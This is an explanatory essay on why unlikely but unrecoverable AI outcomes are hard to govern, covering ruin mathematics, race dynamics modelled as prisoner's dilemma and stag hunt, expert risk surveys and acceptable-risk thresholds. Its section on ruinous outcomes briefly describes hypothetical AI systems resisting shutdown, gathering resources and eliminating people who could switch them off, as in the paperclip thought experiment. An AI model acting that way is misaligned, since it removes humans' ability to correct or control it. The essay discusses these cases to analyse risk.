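# Ruin risks and collective action in advanced AI development: why unlikely but unrecoverable outcomes are hard to govern

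## Unrecoverable outcomes and shared decisions: the basic ideas

Some researchers think the worst harms that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause would be unrecoverable. They mean human extinction, or a future in which people no longer govern their own affairs. Even if such an outcome is unlikely, it makes AI hard to govern for two reasons. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis handles unrecoverable losses poorly. The companies and states that build AI also compete with one another, so none of them alone sets the level of danger. Research on these problems draws on probability theory, economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

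### Ruin, large harm and irreversible change

A gambler who loses only part of his money can keep playing, but one who bets everything and loses has to stop, so later luck cannot help him. Probability theorists and insurers call this ruin, meaning a loss from which the party that suffers it cannot recover, so that it can make no later decisions or gains. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, introduce the idea with the same example and give the extinction of a species as its counterpart in biology. They describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, meaning that a process that reaches it stops there, however good its prospects were.

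Harm can be enormous without amounting to ruin. The financial crash of 2008 spread across the world because financial firms had come to depend so closely on one another, but the world economy survived, and governments could change their rules afterwards. The crash did ruin some banks. Whether a loss counts as ruin therefore depends on who suffers it, since a firm can go bankrupt and leave its industry in good health. For this reason, Taleb and colleagues distinguish private risks from public ones. Whether a man bets his farm is largely his own affair, while policy makers are responsible for society as a whole.

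A change can be irreversible without being ruinous, although Taleb and colleagues list irreversibility among the marks of ruin, as the opposite of "recoverable". A change is irreversible if nobody can restore what was there before. A city that demolishes its medieval centre can never get it back, but its inhabitants keep their livelihoods and can plan better next time. Ruin also leaves the loser unable to do anything further. The distinction matters for new technology because inventions such as the printing press are irreversible too, and a rule against every irreversible change would forbid most lasting improvements along with the disasters.

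### Which AI outcomes might be ruinous

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord and treats any risk of human extinction, or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, as existential. An existential catastrophe is ruin at the scale of humanity, and extinction is the clearest case.

Loss of human control is a less obvious example of an unrecoverable outcome. People might survive in a world where AI systems determine what happens and nobody can correct them or switch them off. The usual argument for this possibility is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps itself running and gathers resources. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips eventually eliminates the people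 who might turn it off. The example shows how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, but not how likely that is.

The remaining candidate is permanent domination by a few. Bostrom calls a technological lead large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses the possibility that a sudden leap in AI could give a single company such an advantage. The outcome would be ruin for everyone except the winners, but only if it lasted, and dictatorships and empires have so far ended. Counting domination as ruin therefore requires explaining what would keep these rulers in power when earlier ones fell. AI-driven surveillance is one possible explanation. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which governments watch their citizens, citizens resist, and governments respond with closer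 surveillance and tighter control.

Most writing on these outcomes describes them as sudden. Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and breaks it into steps. First, a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, causes a disruption. The disruption then spreads everywhere through the world's connected infrastructure. Nothing counteracts it, because each resource the system gains makes the next one easier to take.

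Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and rival blocs have split the world economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash during the blackouts, riots follow, governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

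An obvious objection to the idea of gradual ruin is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as the present one, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic showed that crises can now spread quickly, but most economies recovered from it, so the example doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. A gradual process could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but anyone who claims it could cause ruin must also explain why the survivors could not rebuild.

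Still, a sudden catastrophe could be traced, at least in hindsight, to one system that should not have been built, whereas on the gradual route no single release is decisive and every company can truthfully say that its own product did little damage. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different safeguards for the two routes. To prevent the sudden one, the most advanced development would be centrally controlled, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. To prevent the gradual one, a network of bodies would monitor particular sectors and share data.

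### Expected value, and where ruin strains it

People who weigh uncertain outcomes usually begin with expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kasirzadeh gives a small case. A language model offers wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and a liability claim costs $500,000 on average. If the other 99% of consultations cost nothing, the expected cost of each one is

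0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000.

Suppose a clinic earns $6,000 from each consultation and comes out $1,000 ahead on average. Over many thousands of consultations, its profit per consultation should settle near that average. But if the clinic has only $400,000 and no insurance, one early claim would close it before it had done enough consultations to earn that average. The chance of facing at least one such claim also rises with every consultation, as with any small risk taken repeatedly.

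Taleb and colleagues conclude that expected value is the wrong tool wherever ruin is possible. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs any finite gain. That is a strong assumption, and someone who thinks the loss is vast but finite can still weigh it by multiplying its size by its probability.

### Costs that fall on others

The clinic in the example risks its own money, but much of what an AI developer puts at risk belongs to other people. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Factory smoke is the standard example of a cost, and a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the neighbour's orchard provides a benefit. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the drivers who bought the cars.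 They expect companies to spend too little on preventing harms they don't have to pay for. Future generations are the extreme case, since people not yet born cannot sue, boycott or vote.

Extinction is an unusual externality because it would kill the developers too, which gives them a real motive to be careful. But that motive is small relative to the total loss. In a world of 8 billion people, the employees of a 1,000-person company would account for one in every 8 million deaths, and self-interest alone gives the company no reason to consider the other deaths.

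Safety from such a catastrophe is what economists call a public good: one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. National defence is another example. If an AI catastrophe is avoided, people everywhere benefit, including the owners of companies that took no care at all. Contributions to a public good need not be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* entry also counts restraint, as when factories limit their pollution. A developer that slows down contributes in the same way.

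Free riding means enjoying a public good while others pay for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they share the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Whatever the other does, each does better by not paying, so they get no station. Neither has actually ridden free, since there is no station to enjoy, but the temptation to do so was enough to prevent it from existing.

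### Two games, one payoff apart

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, may face the same temptation. In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or pace. Racing means developing capabilities at full speed, and pacing means developing them only as fast as safety work advances. In each cell of the table below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

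| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so they end with 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with this kind of game in 1950 while working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by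 testifying against the other.

A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own choice. In the table, mutual racing is an equilibrium because a developer that switched to pacing alone would fall from 2 to 0. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium because either developer could rise from 4 to 5 by switching to racing.

In another version of this example, the reward for racing while the other company paces falls from 5 to 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. This might happen because customers distrust the company that rushed, or because a regulator fines it.

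| Coordination game | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A developer now prefers to pace if it expects its rival to pace, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3, but still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race, for 2 rather than 0. This is a coordination game, in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they defect. Game theorists call this version the stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, mutual pacing and mutual racing, and both developers prefer the first.

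Mutual restraint is now possible but far from certain. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 from racing, so pacing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. With these numbers, a developer that thinks its rival is as likely to pace as to race will race, even though neither developer would gain by racing against a rival it trusted to pace. Enough assurance that the rival will pace would therefore lead each developer to pace. Assurance would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

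Which table fits the AI industry is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one issue to the next. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) argues that developing common AI platforms is mostly a coordination problem, while in competitive races each party's interests conflict with the group's. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first in their pessimistic analysis. They concede that this advantage may not exist, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

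### Who decides and who bears the risk

Developers choose how fast to go, and caution has definite disadvantages for them. Askell and colleagues list the money spent on testing and research, the lead that a delay may forfeit, and the revenue lost by not building some profitable systems. Profit is not the only motive, since some staff and investors care how their companies' products affect other people. But investors still have a financial incentive to favour speed, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, while their possible gains have no limit.

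Governments can change the payoffs in the tables through regulation and liability law. Askell and colleagues argue that this is difficult because good rules require a detailed understanding of the technology, and because companies can move to countries with laxer rules. The governments that would have to impose restraint are also rivals themselves. Much of the research that de Neufville reviews concerns races between them to develop military AI.

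Everyone other than the developers bears the risk without deciding how large it should be. Customers could in principle refuse unsafe products, but they can't judge the safety of a complex model, and waiting to see which models fail doesn't protect them if the first serious failure is unrecoverable. People who never buy the product don't have even this influence over developers. In a democracy they can vote, but only for their own government, and the developer may be in another country.

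Two questions follow, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether a small chance of ruin justifies restraint, given what would be lost by it. The second is why restraint, if justified, is so hard to achieve, even among parties who would all be safer with it.

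## Estimating small risks and adding them up

A risk small enough to take once may be far too large to take every year, because the total danger depends on how often people take the risk and whether it shrinks over time. The probability is also hard to estimate when the event has never happened.

### How repeated risks accumulate

Let *p* be the probability of ruin each time someone takes a particular risk. The chance of surviving once is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of surviving *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of ruin at some point along the way is whatever remains:

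1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the cumulative chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, after fifty attempts and 63.4% after a hundred. It passes 50% on the 69th attempt. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the cumulative chance grows more slowly, reaching 63% after 10,000 attempts.

Taleb and colleagues base their case for precaution on this result. Someone who accepts a tiny risk of ruin because it is a one-off has the same reason to accept another tomorrow. Since the total probability of ruin approaches certainty as such risks are repeated, they conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The website Resilience quotes Taleb applying the idea to personal habits. He says that climbing mountains, riding a motorcycle and flying a small plane each make little difference to life expectancy, but together shorten it considerably. Societies have more time than individuals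 to accumulate risk in this way because they outlive their members.

Small risks also add up when different parties take them. If 50 developers each take a single 1% risk of destroying everyone, each considers only its own 1% risk, but humanity faces a total risk of 39.5%. Rozendal (2020), in *The problem of collective ruin*, compares such situations to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each add a few animals to a shared pasture together destroy it. Rozendal advises against any action that might raise the risk of existential catastrophe unless it has obvious benefits that outweigh the increase.

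Taleb also distinguishes an average over people from an average over time. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of increasing a player's money by 10% and a 1% chance of taking all of it. Across a large crowd of players, each round multiplies the total money by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 on average. After 100 rounds the crowd has about 5,000 times what it started with, but 37% of the players hold all of it and the other 63% have nothing. A single player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. Humanity resembles the single player, because there are no other humanities whose winnings could offset its loss.

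### Risks that shrink or share a cause

These totals assume that *p* stays the same. If instead the first attempt carries a 1% risk and each later attempt is half as risky as the one before, the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2%. The exact chance of ruin over an endless series of attempts is slightly lower, at 1.99%, because ruin can happen only once. A player who keeps going forever therefore has about a 98% chance of avoiding ruin.

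If the sum of the risks has a limit, and no single attempt is certain to be fatal, there is some chance of never meeting ruin. If the sum grows without limit, ruin is eventually certain, though it may take an extremely long time. For example, if the risk is 1% on the first attempt, 1/2 of 1% on the second, 1/3 of 1% on the third, and so on, the sum has no limit, yet the chance of ruin within a million attempts is only about 13%.

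Taleb and colleagues are therefore right that a society cannot keep taking the same risk of ruin indefinitely. They are less convincing in treating every such risk as inevitable, because a society that accepts one risk doesn't have to accept the next, and it may learn enough from the first to make the second safer. It is unclear whether AI risks will shrink in this way. Better safety research would reduce them, while more capable models and more developers would increase them.

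The assumption that the risks are independent can also fail. Suppose physicists think there is a 1% chance that a new kind of experiment would always destroy the Earth and a 99% chance that it is always harmless. A hundred such experiments carry a total risk of 1%, all of it from the first, rather than the 63% they would carry if each had an independent 1% risk. Some AI risks may share a cause in this way, for example if a training method is either safe or unsafe in general. But each new model is more capable than the last, so surviving one release is weaker evidence that the next is safe than it would be if the models were identical.

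### Dangerous states, dangerous transitions and delay

For risks that continue through time, economists use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) adds up the hazard rate over all future time and calls the total the cumulative risk *X*. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−*X*), which is above zero only if *X* is finite. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to 1 over 1,000 years, which gives a 37% chance of surviving that long, and the chance keeps falling towards zero as more time passes.

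Technology can create two kinds of risk. State risk comes from remaining at a certain level of technology, such as knowing how to make nuclear weapons without a reliable way to prevent their use. Transition risk comes from developing something new, as when a laboratory first works with a dangerous virus or a company builds an AI system whose effects will be immediate and unknown.

Delay increases state risk. If a civilisation faces a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year until it develops a protection, the total chance is 22% if that takes 50 years and 12% if it takes 25. If the civilisation permanently stopped advancing before then, catastrophe would be certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore argue that, once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

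With transition risk, the effect of delay depends on how the hazard rate changes with the speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard rate as proportional to that speed raised to some power. If the power is 1, developing twice as fast doubles the hazard rate but halves the time spent developing, so the total hazard stays the same. If the power is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate and doubles the total hazard. A power above 1 means that experiments are riskier when run at the same time than when run in sequence. This is plausible for AI if researchers need to study one model before they can make the next one safe.

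Postponing a dangerous step without learning anything delays its risk but doesn't reduce it. Abandoning the step avoids the risk, as the paper acknowledges in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Suppose a new AI system carries a 5% risk of ruin when first built. Meanwhile, the world faces a 0.1% annual risk of ruin from other causes, which the system would remove if all went well. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk from those causes, so it improves the odds of survival only if safety research lowers the 5% to about 4% or less.

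Cumulative risk also depends on how governments behave. In the model, a richer society has more to lose and gives up less by diverting some consumption to safety, so danger can rise with technology at first and then fall as people grow wealthier. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which safety policy follows a fixed timetable regardless of technology, and the hazard rate at time *t* is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, cumulative risk is finite and survival is possible, but if it grows faster, like (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and ruin is certain.

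In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries may fund dangerous technology because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are. This objection is particularly relevant to AI because racing developers and governments do not follow a single planner's policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that acceleration can increase risk when policy fails badly enough or when speed directly adds to the danger. Both could happen in an AI race.

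In one version of its model, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the less hopeful assumption that the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Steady exponential growth then raises the hazard rate by the same amount every year. Cumulative risk grows without limit, and humanity would need to change the relationship between wealth and danger to survive.

### Estimating a probability without a track record

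An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in flight. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to draw on either. In such cases only rough expert judgement is available, and refusing to use it doesn't avoid the choice, because doing nothing is one of the options.

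One approach is to survey researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, has done so since 2016, and published its December 2024 survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian press, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. The main question was how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very large figures. In the pooled answers to three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more.

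About nine in ten of the people invited to take the survey did not reply, and researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a 10% answer is not a 10% forecast of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the previous round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that three of the four versions of the question used in 2023 produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. Wording made a much larger difference elsewhere in the latest survey. The median date respondents gave for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for the automation of every occupation, which sounds almost the same, it was 2098.

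The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects predictions and later checks their accuracy. In the spring of 2026, it asked the narrower question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Its respondents included superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median answers below come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of an article by that news agency.

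| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress in AI. The experts' medians imply a hazard rate of 0.06% to 0.09% a year throughout the century. Either a lasting dangerous state or a single dangerous transition whose date nobody can predict would produce a flat rate like this.

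The death of a tenth of humanity would be an immense harm, but not ruin at the scale of humanity. Yet FRI's experts gave it a lower probability than the AI researchers gave to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The answers do not strictly contradict each other, since people could lose control of their future without dying, but they show that an estimate means little without the question that produced it. FRI once asked how many members of its panel would later choose a certain description of AI progress, then presented the answers as a plain probability. A discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* includes the criticism of this and FRI's correction.

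Individual experts sometimes give higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses answers ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. He suggests that they vary partly because people in some communities customarily give a number even when the honest answer is "I don't know".

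### Building an estimate from scenarios

Forecasters can also break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. With invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds an AI system capable of causing ruin. Given that, there is a 10% chance that the system acts against human interests, then a 25% chance that safeguards fail to stop it, and then a 10% chance that the damage is permanent. The result is

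0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

The breakdown makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it covers only one route to disaster and leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Differences that two forecasters might regard as minor at each step also multiply. If another forecaster's estimate is lower by a factor of 3.2 at each of the four steps, her total is about 0.002%, a hundred times smaller.

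*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar method for biological threats. It starts with a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the probability of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The paper uses those estimates to infer how much the yearly risk rises during a dangerous period, and forecasts of disasters that kill 1%, 10% or all of humanity to infer how deadly such events might be. The tournament's participants disagreed considerably, with superforecasters putting the total risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts putting it at 6%.

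*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses routes to catastrophe that nobody has imagined. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first group. To enlarge the second, the paper proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes, including their causes and what might have limited the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would then estimate each story's probability and losses. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

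The precedent for the proposal is American terrorism insurance. A federal programme once asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. This exercise supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate their losses from the bomb but not how likely it was.

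The mathematics also fits large recoverable losses better than ruin. The simplest model assumes that catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate and that each causes a loss of random size, then adds up the losses. If catastrophes arrive every 20 years and cost $10 billion on average, the expected loss is $500 million a year. The model assumes that another catastrophe can always follow, which is not true after ruin. The procedure could still improve estimates of the smaller disasters that might lead to ruin. Carpenter and colleagues think it would also restrain exaggerated fears by forcing people to spell out how an implausible disaster would happen.

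### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be far larger than one in a billion. Let *X* now stand for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument. Then

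P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A report might estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, using an argument that has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, then the chance of both is one in a million. That is a thousand times larger than the report's own figure, so the report's figure hardly affects the total risk.

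A one-in-a-thousand allowance for error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Mistakes can lie in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

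Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle collider in New York state, might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years. They estimated how much strange matter those collisions would have produced and how much would have ended up in stars, then used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

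The argument had about 30 steps. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the accumulation formula gives 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%, as the chance of at least one error. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Their correction relied on further theory that could itself be mistaken, but it lowered the estimated upper limit on the risk.

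The worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments, each of which would still apply if the previous one failed. First, black holes should evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that were trapped in planets and stars. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance of an undiscovered mistake must be many orders of magnitude larger than that, even for an argument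 this well supported.

Ord and colleagues concede that nobody really knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument for safety fails. A mistake in that argument does not show that the activity is dangerous, and any estimate is largely a guess. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. People have at least proposed mechanisms by which a collider or an advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe.

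The correction affects AI estimates unevenly. An estimate of 10% barely moves when someone allows for a small chance of error. But if a developer claimed that the risk from a new model was one in a billion, the reliability of the developer's reasoning would matter far more than the number. The correction lowers estimates of near-certain doom, because if the arguments behind them are wrong, the risk is probably lower. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and a team of critics assigned to argue that the danger is real.

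### Numerical limits on acceptable ruin

In 1942 some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether its heat could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the entire atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later discussed the problem with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 account, the work would stop if the chance was higher than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued.

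Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gave no such probability in their 1946 technical report, so it is unclear whether anyone ever calculated a figure to compare with Compton's limit. They found that burning nitrogen would lose more energy as radiation than it would release. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954, designers at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb and got 15. Ord and colleagues use this as an example of model failure, because the designers understood the physics but had left out reactions involving one form of lithium.

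A limit of three in a million is also less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it amounted to some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. Ord and colleagues did the same calculation for the LHC. If society would tolerate no more than 1,000 expected deaths from it, the probability of destroying the Earth must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million in a world of 6.5 billion people. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

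Tegmark has since proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a highly advanced system escapes human control, before building one. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended in 2024 that companies state how much risk is too much, but base most decisions on what a model can do, because capabilities are easier to measure reliably than risk. Their advice accounts for the main weakness of a numerical limit, which is that nobody can enforce it without a credible estimate of the risk.

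Some estimates of AI risk already exceed existing standards. In a study published in June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk over three anonymous rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. The experts judged 18 of the categories more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable and require action. However, the study's definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion, which the world could survive. Limits written for harm on that scale don't establish an acceptable probability of ruin, which would presumably be far lower.

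### Disagreement by a factor of 100

Suppose two governments want only to save as many people as possible worldwide. They are considering a pause that would halve the risk of extinction from AI. Both accept that the pause would also cause 4 million deaths by delaying medicines and reducing economic growth. The first government puts the risk at 1%, so in a world of 8 billion people it expects the pause to save 40 million lives, ten times as many as would be lost. The second puts the risk at 0.01% and expects the pause to save 400,000 lives, a tenth as many as would be lost. They disagree only about the size of the risk, but each expects the other's policy to cause millions more deaths than its own.

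A shorter pause may not be an acceptable compromise. If the benefits and costs both shrink in proportion to its length, the first government still wants the longest possible pause and the second still wants none. A numerical limit on risk helps only if both governments accept it. Both estimates of the risk are far above three in a million, but the second government would think that a limit that low requires giving up benefits that outweigh the danger.

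Experience won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose the two figures are yearly hazard rates. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90.4% on the first view and 99.9% on the second. After ten such years, an observer who initially thought the two views equally likely would give the second a probability of only 52.5%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but nobody could use it. Smaller accidents might help if both sides agreed beforehand on what those accidents would show about the risk of ruin.

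The uncertainty also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer believes the risk estimate it reports. A developer that profits from speed has a motive to report a low risk, and one that is ahead may gain from persuading its rivals that the risk is high. Because experts sincerely disagree so widely, either company can cite a respectable source for the estimate that suits it.

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree about what would raise or lower it. According to Insider.gr, both the optimists and the pessimists among FRI's forecasters thought slower AI progress would lower the danger considerably. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Such agreement may be enough for precautions that require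 little sacrifice, but it does not settle how much medical progress or growth to give up for a lower risk. The two governments' answers to that question would still differ by a factor of 100.

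## Does a small chance of ruin justify restraint?

Even people who agree on the probability of ruin can disagree about what to do. The case for restraint is easiest to examine as a chain of claims:

1. The outcome would be unrecoverable.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Its badness far exceeds anything the gamble could gain.
4. Restraint would lower its probability.
5. Restraint carries no comparable danger of its own.
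6. Developers should therefore hold back.
7. Because one developer's restraint is not enough, they must hold back together.

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the idea with a taxi ride. A drawbridge has begun to lift, and the driver asks a passenger, who is travelling with two family members, whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger obviously refuses. Writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Häggström compares the driver to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. But he notes that in the AI case nobody knows the probability, the stakes are vastly larger, and Altman has not asked the people whose lives he may be risking.

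Häggström thinks each difference strengthens the case for restraint, but the larger stakes don't clearly do so, because the possible benefits grow along with the danger. A passenger who refuses to risk his life to save five minutes might accept the same risk to get a dying child to hospital. The third claim is true in the taxi story because the gain there is trivial, so it needs a separate argument for AI.

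The first claim is true of extinction. It is true of lost control or lasting domination only if people could never reverse them.

### How small is negligible?

Everyone ignores some chance of catastrophe. Häggström notes that crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. But a one-in-a-million chance, in a world of 8 billion people, means 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. He gives that figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses.

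The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%. He argues that AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces.

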